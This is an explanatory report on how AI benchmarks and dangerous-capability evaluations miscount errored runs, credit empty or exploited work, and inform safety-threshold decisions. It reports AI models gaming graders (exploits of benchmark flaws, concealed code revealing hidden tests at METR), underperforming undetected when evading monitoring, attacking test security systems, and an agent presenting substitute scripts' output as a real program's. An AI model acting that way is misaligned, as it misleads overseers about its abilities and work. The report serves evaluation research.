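Their own pipeline also rejected a correct repair. An agent fixed a bug and added a test to an existing file, as a careful programmer might. When the pipeline tried to add the project developers' tests to the same file, it hit a conflict and recorded the case as a failure. It should have recorded "unable to determine", because the final check never ran.

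Le and colleagues found these faults by investigating individual failures, so their study does not establish how often the faults occur. Still, the faults show that a score can be too low even when every sample has a verdict. Help Net Security suggests that buyers of AI repair tools ask how the makers counted timeouts and pipeline errors.

Inspect could produce the same confusion. According to UK AISI's *Errors and Limits*, an older page of the documentation, Inspect scores a sample that reaches its time, message or token limit, nearly always as incorrect, rather than counting it as an error. This makes sense when an agent keeps repeating itself without making progress, but a stalled tool can also use up the time limit.

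UK AISI offers two partial remedies. An evaluator can set a separate timeout for each command, so that one stalled command does not use up all the available time. The `working_limit` setting excludes time spent on rate-limited requests and waiting for shared resources.

The service that runs the model can also cause errors. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, ran the same open model, GLM-4.6, through 15 providers on a set of difficult science questions. The model scored around 80% through some providers and below 40% through others. Across its tests, Epoch AI traced provider errors to causes including rate limits and shortened or empty replies.

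Inspect's standard list of reasons for a verdict attributes an empty reply to the model under test, and by default the reply scores zero. Even if the provider lost the text, the failure is attributed to the model and the sample counts as scored. The accuracy alone does not reveal these empty replies, but Inspect can keep the reason for each verdict, so an evaluator can search for a cluster of them.

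In another case from Epoch AI's analysis, OpenAI disclosed that it had tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 real programming problems in SWE-bench Verified because of "infrastructure challenges". A model that solved 70% of the 477 would score 66.8% on the full set if all 23 missing problems counted as failures and 71.4% if they all counted as successes, a difference of 4.6 percentage points.

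The stated reason suggests that the models did not cause the errors, but problems that are hard to set up might also be unusually easy or hard to solve. A fair comparison with another model would use the same 477 problems.

### What evaluators have to report

Official guidance on automated evaluations is recent and voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft about benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST's notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft as covering three stages: choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results.

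NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, does not cover how to interpret results. It refers readers to the NIST draft and other documents for problems specific to testing agents. The NIST practices are voluntary, so how an errored sample is treated still depends largely on the harness and the evaluator's settings.

An evaluator can at least disclose how it counts samples that errored. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) asked six models how many language errors each of 123 passages contained. A reply without a readable number scored zero on one measure and was left out of another. Yang reports that the second measure used all 123 passages for five of the models and between 117 and 121 for Gemini 3.1, depending on the prompt. Readers can use these counts to see which model had missing answers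 and how much they could have affected the results.

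## Benchmarks that gave credit for no work

A grader can also reach a verdict on every sample and still pass an agent that did none of the work.

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published an audit of eight *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Their test agent solved none of the tasks, yet *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that it scored 100% on five benchmarks and roughly 100% on a sixth. It also scored about 98% on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose AI assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a desktop computer.

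*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the audit to ten benchmarks the following month. Its tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, list its flaws and build a program that scores as highly as possible without doing the tasks. The tool reported 219 flaws, and its programs reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. On OSWorld, the new program got credit for all 369 tasks.

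Most of the test agents' high scores came from copying exposed answers or interfering with the grader. But the audit also found graders that can award a pass without examining anything, which is a separate fault that needs a different fix.

### Leaked answers and altered results

NetArena, a benchmark about managing computer networks, keeps 5,000 questions and their correct answers in a public code repository. An agent that looks up an answer there gets full marks. The grader is right to mark the answer correct, but the score is misleading as a measure of the agent's ability. Failing closed would not change the score, because every check ran.

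In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for misleading scores in 2,385 recorded runs on 15 benchmarks. They counted a score as misleading only if the benchmark exposed a shortcut, the agent used it and the grader gave credit for the result. In one run, the task was to design a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list in order. The agent got full marks for submitting a published optimal design, with no recorded search for a design of its own.

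Shao and colleagues also note that an invalid scoring path can mislead "with no strategic agent behavior at all". A silent pass is one example. They measure inflation as the score obtained through the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. An agent that does nothing should normally score zero, so any points it gets are inflation.

The grader for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, runs its tests in the same isolated environment as the agent's code, which can change the results that the grader reads. Counting completed checks would not reveal this, because the altered record shows a full set of passes.

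Failing open can make tampering easier. In FrontierSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the harness reads the score from a file that the grader is supposed to write. If the grader stops early, the harness accepts any score already in the file. A harness that failed closed would first confirm that the grader had finished and had written the file.

Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the benchmarks. Their first patches blocked nearly all the original exploits, but a second BenchJack run found new ones, and only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. Patching worked poorly where the agent and the grader shared an environment, because fixing that requires a redesign. On the four more securely designed benchmarks, three rounds of patching brought the share below 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, though a different attacker might still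 find exploits that BenchJack missed.

### Graders that pass an empty result

Terminal-Bench, a set of technical tasks, runs tests after the agent finishes. The harness extracts the results from the printed output, and the grader combines them with Python's `all()`, which returns true for an empty list. A task would therefore pass if the harness could not extract any results from the output.

As with Jeon's gate, the fix is to compare the results with a list of expected tests and to block if that list is empty.

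SWE-bench Verified lacks the second safeguard. For each problem, it stores a list of tests that passed before the repair and should still pass afterwards. According to Wang and colleagues, the grader treats an empty list as satisfied. That is reasonable if a problem has no such tests, but a data fault could also leave the list empty, and the grader does not distinguish the two cases.

The same grader looks for test results in a marked section of the log and, if it finds none, searches the entire log. This fallback resembles the "fail functional" approach that MITRE describes, since it keeps the grader working when it should report that it could not determine the result.

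MLE-bench, which tests agents on 75 machine-learning competitions from Kaggle, can record a run as non-failing even when the scoring function crashes. After the grader checks the submission's format, a wrapper around each competition's scoring function catches any exception, logs a warning and returns no score. Later code does not treat the missing score as a failure. Wang and colleagues do not claim that such a run wins a medal, so the error may affect only the count of failed runs.

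The three faults are easy to confirm by reading the code, but the programs that earned the headline scores used other methods. The paper does not report how often an ordinary run triggers any of the faults. It also lists 89 tasks for Terminal-Bench in one place and 241 in another, which is a reason for some caution about its exact rates.

### Credit for an empty answer

τ-bench (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier case, in which no results were missing and nothing crashed. An agent handles requests from a simulated customer of an airline or an online shop. At the end of the conversation, the grader compares the company's database with a stored copy of the correct final state.

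Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. But an agent that never answers the customer also leaves the database unchanged, and the grader passes it.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o, a capable OpenAI model at the time, passed 35% of the airline tasks.

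A second shortcut affected 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks. In those tasks, the grader searched the agent's reply for a piece of text from the database, so an agent that recited the entire database would pass. Together, the two shortcuts let a worthless agent score 40% on the airline tasks.

Subtracting the idle agent's score from a model's score does not fix the problem. Suppose there are 100 airline tasks, 38 impossible and 62 possible. A model that passes 35 tasks may have solved anywhere from none to 35 of the possible ones, a success rate between 0% and 56%. It may also have failed impossible tasks by changing a ticket when it should have refused, a mistake an idle agent never makes. Separate scores for possible and impossible tasks would remove this ambiguity.

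τ-bench's basic grading rule seems to have survived the finding. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) still describes success as a match between the final database and a target, and credits this rule with showing whether the agent understood the task. That cannot be right for an impossible request, where an agent can match the target without reading a word. The description leaves open whether the maintainers have changed individual tasks.

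Zhu and colleagues found a similar fault in WebArena, which tests agents on websites. Some of its tasks have "N/A" as the correct answer, and the language model that grades them accepts an empty reply.

They did repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can attack vulnerable web applications. One check counted an attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the database had never executed the command. They estimated that this check had inflated performance by 32.5%. Together, their repairs to the benchmark removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points.

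### Taking a finished job for a correct one

A careless grader may count a program's output as correct just because the program ended normally. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) measured how misleading a normal exit can be. They asked four language models to write computer-aided design (CAD) code that builds mechanical parts, such as flanges and brackets, from written specifications, and their grader then measured the parts. The benchmark has 13 tasks with 122 checks in total.

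When the models wrote the code in a single attempt, without seeing any measurements, they reported that they were done in 153 of 156 cases. Only about 64% of those reports were correct. In 22 cases, the program ran normally and produced a valid solid shape, but the part failed at least one check. A grader that checked only whether the program finished normally and the model claimed success would have passed all 22.

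When the harness required a model to see measurements of its final part before reporting completion, the number of wrong parts reported as finished fell from 22 to 5, and 96% of the completion reports were correct. The harness did not reveal which checks the part had failed, so the models still had to compare the measurements with the specification.

The grader also had gaps, so after an engineering review of their test suite, Rodrigues and colleagues added checks on hole depth, exact bolt-hole position, centre of mass and other properties. One model had made an 8 mm plate with four holes just 5 mm deep, and only the stricter grader caught the mistake.

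They had kept the code from every attempt, so they could rebuild and regrade 519 parts. The stricter grader changed 18 verdicts from pass to fail and none from fail to pass. Of those 18 parts, 17 were valid shapes that a model had reported as finished. These 17 make up about a third of the 48 failures of this kind in the collection.

The one-way change is to be expected, because new requirements can easily turn a pass into a fail but hardly ever the reverse. The regrading therefore could not show whether the original grader had been too strict.

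A separate audit found that the grader was sometimes too strict. A mechanical engineer, who was a co-author but had written neither the specifications nor the grader, judged 81 parts without seeing the grader's verdicts. The engineer's verdicts differed from the grader's on 14 parts, ten of which were L-shaped brackets with an ambiguous specification. The engineer passed the other four, which the grader had failed.

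### Credit for part of a task

Benchmarks for simulated robots use a *success checker*, a hand-written rule that determines from the simulation's state whether the robot has completed its task. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the checkers in three such benchmarks.

In one task, the robot has to shake a bottle, but the checker reports success once the robot has lifted the bottle 3 cm. In another, the robot has to pick up two bottles, one with each arm. The checker rejects a correct attempt unless both bottles are also at the centre of the table, a requirement that is not in the instruction.

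Song and colleagues use "phantom success" for credit wrongly given and "silent failure" for credit wrongly withheld. Rodrigues and colleagues use "silent failure" for almost the opposite, a faulty part that a model reports as finished.

To find such errors, a language model compared each task's instruction with the checker's code and proposed situations in which the two might disagree. It then recreated them in the simulator. Song and colleagues counted a defect only if it met three conditions:

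- Pictures of the scene clearly show that a person reading the instruction would disagree with the checker.
- The checker's verdict comes from the benchmark's unmodified code.
- The situation can arise in the simulation through the robot's movements, or when a released object comes to rest. An object that a program has placed in mid-air does not count.

The model proposed 568 situations from 142 tasks. The checker gave the predicted verdict in 183 of them, and a review of the pictures reduced these to 61 distinct defects in 49 tasks, with the same flaw in the same task counted only once.

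| Benchmark | Credit wrongly given | Credit wrongly withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 20 | 11 | 31 |
| RoboCasa365 | 17 | 1 | 18 |
| RoboDojo | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| All three | 40 | 21 | 61 |

The most common cause, with 17 defects, was that the checker never tested a condition in the instruction, such as shaking the bottle. These defects are the closest to silent passes, because that part of the task had no check. Another 16 occurred because the checker relied on indirect signals. In one, the robot had to put a computer mouse on a stand. The checker treated the command to open the gripper as proof that the robot had released the mouse, and reported success while the gripper still held it 21 cm above the stand.

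Fifteen defects withheld credit because the checker required something the instruction did not state. In ten other cases the checker accepted too large an area, and in three it ran too early, for example while a stack of blocks was still toppling.

Two people independently confirmed all 61 defects. They also examined 50 of the rejected candidates and found no real defects. The total is probably too low, however, because the model generated at most four situations per task.

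Song and colleagues then repaired the checkers and rescored recorded runs from existing robot-control models. The repairs changed up to 9.1% of the verdicts on a model's runs. Scores fell by about 3 to 4 percentage points on RoboTwin 2.0, while one model's score on RoboDojo rose from 30.0% to 39.1%. The models' rankings stayed the same on all three benchmarks.

The defects had little effect on the rankings, but the averages hide large changes on individual tasks. On a task that required pressing a bell, one model's success rate fell from 95% to 20%, another model lost all its successes, and a third kept all of its own. A buyer who relied on the original scores to choose a robot for that task could have chosen badly.

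### Testing the grader before the models

A benchmark's developers can catch many of these faults by first running control agents whose correct scores they already know:

1. *Run a reference solution to every task.* It should pass, and if it does not, the task or the grader is wrong. Rodrigues and colleagues required this before they scored any model.
2. *Run an agent that does nothing.* Wang and colleagues treat any task on which an empty response scores above zero as flawed.
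3. *Run agents that return rubbish.* One might return random text, another a correctly formatted file of meaningless values. A third could list every possible answer, and a fourth could declare every task impossible.
4. *Inspect each task on which an idle or rubbish agent earned credit.* Repair the grader or remove the task.
5. *Publish what the control agents earned beside the models' scores.* Keep crashed tasks in the total, as for any errored sample, and repeat the controls whenever the tasks, grader or harness change.

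Wang and colleagues' rule for the second step is a little too strict, because refusing an impossible request is a useful skill that a benchmark should be able to test. In τ-bench, the grader could also require the agent to look up the ticket and tell the customer that the airline cannot change it. If that is impractical, the developers can keep the task and report its results separately.

Testing a grader requires several kinds of worthless submission because each one tests a different assumption. An agent that submits nothing would probably not reveal the fault in MLE-bench, which appears only when a submission passes the format check and then crashes the scoring function. In OSWorld, 30 of the 369 tasks give credit for declaring the task infeasible, and the grader checks only whether that declaration was the agent's last action, so an agent that declared every task infeasible would score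 about 8%.

For τ-bench's airline tasks, the published results would have looked like this:

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% |
| Does nothing except recite the database | 40% |
| Based on GPT-4o | 35% |

Few readers who saw the first two rows would have taken 35% as a measure of skill. The controls are also cheap because their agents need no language model, although a simulated customer or a grading model still costs money.

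### What the controls miss

Running an idle agent tests how a grader handles an empty answer, but not how it handles an empty set of test results. In Terminal-Bench, if an agent does nothing, the tests still run and report failures, so the grader correctly rejects the attempt. The fault appears only when the test run itself breaks. To find it, a developer has to give the grader an empty set of results directly, as in Jeon's test with a run in which nothing works. A related method deletes a check's refusals to see whether anyone notices.

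An idle agent would also not have exposed most of the defects in the robot and CAD benchmarks. A robot that never moves does not lift the bottle, so the checker correctly fails it, and an agent that builds no part fails every CAD check. Finding these defects takes attempts that are almost right, such as lifting the bottle without shaking it or drilling a hole only part of the way. Developers can write some of these attempts by leaving out one requirement of the task at a time.

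Controls that should score zero also cannot detect a grader that is too strict, since a grader that rejected everything would score them correctly. The reference solution would expose such a grader, but it usually shows only one way to do the task. RoboTwin 2.0 tests its checkers against scripted expert demonstrations, and 11 of its defects still withheld credit from valid attempts. A benchmark therefore needs several different correct solutions, preferably from people who have not read the grader's code.

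Leaked answers and tampering escape these controls too, because the control agents do not look for either.

A benchmark can also break after passing every control. Some OSWorld tasks used live websites, and their graders looked for particular page elements. Zhu and colleagues found that later changes to the sites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks, which lowered one leading agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. An idle agent would still have scored zero on the broken tasks, but rerunning the reference solutions could have exposed them.

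## Tests for dangerous abilities, where a failed run can look like safety

An agent that does nothing should score zero on a benchmark, and that zero is some evidence that the grader works. But developers also test for abilities they hope a model lacks, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended network. On these tests, developers want to see a zero, and a broken tool can produce one as easily as an incapable model can.

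### The closed side changes

A company that tests for a dangerous ability usually sets a threshold score, and a model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards. Suppose the threshold is 65% for the earlier run of 200 samples, 20 of which errored. Counting the errors as wrong gives 60%, which looks safe. The cautious choice here is to assume that the model would have succeeded on all 20, which gives 70%.

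Counting a crash as the model's failure therefore fails closed in a test of quality and open in a test of danger. In a danger test the violation is the model's success, so the rule with worst-case bounds becomes:

```
pass                  if upper bound < danger threshold
violation             if lower bound >= danger threshold
unable to determine   otherwise
```

In the example, the result is again "unable to determine", so a gate that fails closed would require the stronger safeguards until someone reran the 20 samples.

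OpenAI applies this reasoning to refusals. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report on a programming model, gives refusal rates for a multiple-choice test about practical obstacles to making biological weapons. GPT-5.2-thinking refused or gave a deliberately safe answer on 30% of the questions, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.2-thinking's lower published score to these refusals, but it counts refusals as successes when it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold.

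The way an evaluator counts refusals can change a score substantially. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and answers 56 of the other 70 correctly. It scores 56% if refusals count as wrong, 80% if they are left out and 86% if they count as right. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives two human results for the same test: 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile and 80% for the experts' consensus. The same set of replies could therefore score below the individual expert or above the consensus.

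Counting every refusal as correct probably overstates what the model knows, since it would have got some of those questions wrong. A more direct remedy is to test a version of the model trained not to refuse. OpenAI used such a "helpful-only" version for many of its tests of ChatGPT agent.

### Low scores from capable models

Faults in the product can be harder to notice than refusals, which are visible in the transcript. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, could browse the web and run programs. Before the release, the outside group SecureBio gave it hard biology questions that OpenAI's earlier model o3 usually got wrong, and control questions that o3 always got right. During two of these tests, the agent apparently went from searching the web and running code to answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and its scores on the selected questions fell below o3's.

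Someone who saw only those scores would have concluded that the new system was less dangerous than the old one. Control questions give some protection, because a new model that misses questions its predecessor always got right probably wasn't tested fairly.

SecureBio also asked the agent to generate protein sequences with a biological design program. The agent could not install or run the program, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's. A careless grader might record a success and a strict one a failure, but neither would learn whether the agent could use a working copy. The failure is still some evidence of limited ability, since installing software is part of the job, but a person who wanted to misuse the agent could install the program first.

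OpenAI also invited seven biosecurity experts to try the agent. They found it weaker on tasks that required action than on those that required only knowledge, and OpenAI suggests that incomplete responses and technical glitches may have caused this.

Weak prompting also lowers scores, as do time limits, and an attacker may be willing to wait much longer than the evaluator. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound because better prompts, further training, longer runs or better supporting software might bring out more ability.

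Evaluators can vary the help a model gets to see how much its failure depends on that help. In a simulated attack on a small online retailer, OpenAI gave the models only the goal in some runs, a rough plan in others, and partly written attack code in the rest. No model succeeded with only the goal or the plan, but ChatGPT agent and two other models succeeded with the code. Their success makes the failures in the other runs more believable, because it shows that the simulated network was running and that a model could reach the target.

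Repeating a test makes random faults less likely to hide an ability, but it doesn't help if the same tool is missing every time. On its hacking challenges, OpenAI measures whether a model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. A model that succeeds in 20% of single attempts has a 93% chance of at least one success in 12. If a fault ruins a quarter of attempts at random, the single-attempt rate drops to 15%, but the chance of at least one success only drops to 86%.

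A model may also fail a test on purpose. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

### What the UK standard requires

UK AISI tries to catch several of these faults before it accepts a test into its collection on autonomous systems. Black, Arbeid and colleagues, in *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, set out what a developer has to provide:

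- A log showing that a person or a leading model has completed at least one sample. If the test has distinct categories, each category needs one.
- A trial run on a leading model. The developer must read the logs by hand and look for connection errors, tool problems and anything else that could lower the score.
- Tests of any custom tools and scorers, and of the setup if the evaluation fetches outside material such as a dataset.

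The completed sample proves that the task is possible, as a reference solution does in a benchmark. The trial run is still needed, because a log from a person does not prove that a model's tools work.

Other parts of the standard are recommendations. Black and colleagues warn that an overly strict answer format can make a model look less capable than it is. They also recommend that developers ask an expert how he or she would do the task. Experts often have their own tools, and a developer who doesn't know about those tools may severely underestimate what an agent could do.

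One completed sample per category is a weak requirement, since the other samples in the category could all be impossible. The requirements also apply when a developer submits the test, so they would not catch an outage a year later, during the run that informs a release. Every run could include a few samples that the model is known to be able to solve, which would take little extra work. How refusals count in UK AISI's software still depends on the evaluator's settings.

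### One model, three time horizons

Some results are hard to classify even when the test runs properly. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks the model completes 50% of the time. It does not measure how long the model can keep running. A longer horizon means the model can handle larger pieces of work.

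The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with that harness. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model put concealed code in its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

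METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

The first estimate is a day and a half of work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts that roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from Anthropic, and equates 270 hours with nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The middle row is the least informative of the three because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. As a result, the upper end of its interval is more than five years of full-time work.

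METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. All of them depend on how well METR detected cheating, since an attempt with undetected cheating would count as an honest success. METR also thinks the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

A cheating attempt differs from a crash because the model did something that took some skill. But like a crash, it doesn't show whether the model could have done the task without cheating, which is what METR wanted to know.

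METR still reached a conclusion, using other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and the long-term trend in AI abilities. From these it judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach "Critical", the higher of the two danger levels for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy.

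That conclusion is plausible, but weaker than a measurement would have been. Part of the evidence came from OpenAI, whose model was under test, and an argument from the trend cannot rule out a sudden jump, which a test is partly meant to detect. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

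### Caution depends on the use

A company choosing a model for programming work has good reason to use the 11.3-hour figure, because it has no use for a program that passes the tests by cheating. But for someone deciding whether the model needs stronger safeguards, 11.3 hours is the optimistic figure. The cautious figure, 270 hours, is outside the range where METR trusts its own test, so it is sensible to record the result as "unable to determine" and look for other evidence.

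A third user might want to know whether abilities are growing faster. For that user, scoring every model the same way matters most. If METR had counted cheating as failure for earlier models and as success for this one, the change in method would have looked like a jump in ability.

Even within one company, the same reply can count in opposite ways. OpenAI's system cards treat refusals differently from test to test:

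| What OpenAI wants to know | What a refusal counts as |
|---|---|
| Does the model produce forbidden content? | Good behaviour |
| Does it answer a bias question when it has enough information? | A wrong answer |
| Has it crossed a danger threshold in biology? | A success, and so a sign of danger |

All three are reasonable. A single setting for refusals across a whole set of evaluations would be wrong for at least one of them.

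OpenAI's measure for the test in the first row, `not_unsafe`, checks whether the output is free of forbidden content, so an empty reply passes. Unless the harness removes empty replies first, a model that crashed on every prompt would get a perfect safety score.

Tests of how a model behaves under temptation can also fail open. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests that gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. An agent with broken tools would also have made no attempts, but OpenAI reports that Astra solved some tasks legitimately, so its tools must have worked in at least those runs.

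METR applies similar caution to monitoring. It regards GPT-5.6 Sol's overt misbehaviour as partly reassuring, because OpenAI caught and reported it. METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less visibly, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

### When a company cannot rule it out

A company that cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold still has to decide whether to release it. Anthropic faced this decision with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) adds protection against theft of the model and misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or use such weapons.

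Anthropic's policy required the higher protection for any model that had reached the threshold or that the company had not yet found to be sufficiently far below it. The second condition is a fail-closed rule because it puts the burden of proof on anyone claiming that a model is safe.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and the company could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3 protections. Anthropic also found that determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold. It therefore released the model with the ASL-3 protections, continued the evaluation, and kept the option of removing them later.

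OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could add up to crossing it. Two outside tests had been disrupted and a tool that would not install had blocked a third task, so low scores alone would have been poor grounds for treating the agent as below the threshold. OpenAI used almost the same words for GPT-5 shortly afterwards.

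In February 2026, OpenAI extended the approach to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex. It used three tests, covering difficult hacking puzzles, consistent attacks on web applications, and complete operations against a simulated network. OpenAI regards high scores on all three as necessary but not sufficient for the High level. A model that passes all three might therefore be at the High level, and OpenAI treats it as High from that point.

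This makes "cannot rule out" a fairly specific trigger, but it relies on low scores reflecting the model's actual ability. Earlier models had stayed below High because they fell short of the threshold on at least one test, although OpenAI's safety advisers also considered other evidence. A fault that lowered the score on any one of the three tests could therefore help clear a dangerous model.

The consistency test shows how this might happen. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench because of infrastructure problems. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. OpenAI had kept the older model below High because it was not consistent enough. If that model ran on the same 34 challenges, its score on all 40 could be anywhere from 74% to 89%. The missing challenges did no harm in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex, since OpenAI applied the safeguards anyway, but there was less protection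 against a mistaken verdict that GPT-5.2-Codex was below High.

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of the third verdict leading to a definite answer. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for the model. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without detailed human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

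OpenAI then collected more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on known flaws, but the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Under expert supervision, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the underlying computer. OpenAI designated the model Critical on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement.

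| Date | Model | Threshold | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3, weapons | Not ruled out | Released with ASL-3 protections |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, biology | No definitive evidence | Released with High safeguards |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cyber | Not ruled out | Released with High safeguards |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cyber | Not ruled out | Some internal work paused |
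| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cyber | Threshold met | Release planned, with limited access to advanced cyber abilities |

A test can also be inconclusive because it has become too easy. If every recent model scores near the maximum, a high score no longer distinguishes a model just below a threshold from one far above it. In its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes a commitment to meet the reporting standard for its next AI-research threshold for every later frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. That way, compliance does not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what a model can do.

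Anthropic still had to estimate the risk. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of the company's tests of autonomy had reached their ceiling, so its judgment about Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The survey is some evidence, but the views of 16 employees are weak grounds for ruling out a dangerous ability.

### The objection to precaution without a finding

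This approach has drawbacks. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems, and that they will at first cause more friction than it intends. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. Anthropic says some requests will inevitably be blocked by mistake. If the model turns out to be below the threshold, users will have put up with these drawbacks unnecessarily.

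Waiting hurts the developer as well. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said a pause in training in September 2026 put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI has since called for common standards, so that companies that spend longer on testing don't lose out to faster rivals.

The other half of the objection is that a threshold loses its meaning if companies act as though models had crossed it whenever the companies are unsure. Public discussion can easily blur the difference between a model that has crossed a threshold and one that is only being treated as if it had. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.3-Codex stressed the lack of definitive evidence, but Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the model the first that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. Fortune then wrote that OpenAI believed the model had the ability.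 Anthropic's wording caused similar confusion. In a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had.

A High label becomes less useful for telling models apart as more of them receive it, and it no longer helps once they all do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company was treating all three models in a new family, including the cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

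Defenders of the precaution answer that the possible harms are far from equal. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI researcher who could not be sure that ChatGPT agent would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but believed that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". In *Risky Business*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, lists the decision to classify the agent as High without definitive evidence among the practices that other developers could copy.

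Failing closed is also less restrictive than the word "block" suggests. Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex were all released to the public. Anthropic aimed its filters at a narrow range of weapons-related material and let vetted organizations apply for exemptions. A gate of this kind determines which of two levels of protection a model gets, so most users lose little when it fails closed on a harmless model, though security researchers whose work resembles an attack lose more.

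This reply assumes that the extra safeguards exist and work. If they are missing, treating a model as High changes only its label. According to *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical post about the system card, OpenAI did not make clear whether it had put in place the security controls that High requires, and outsiders could hardly check such a claim.

The objection about meaning has a simpler answer, which is to record the action and the verdict separately, as Jeon's repaired gate does. A record of "High safeguards applied, ability undetermined" does not weaken the threshold. OpenAI kept the two separate with Astra, and the public could see the status change once there was better evidence.

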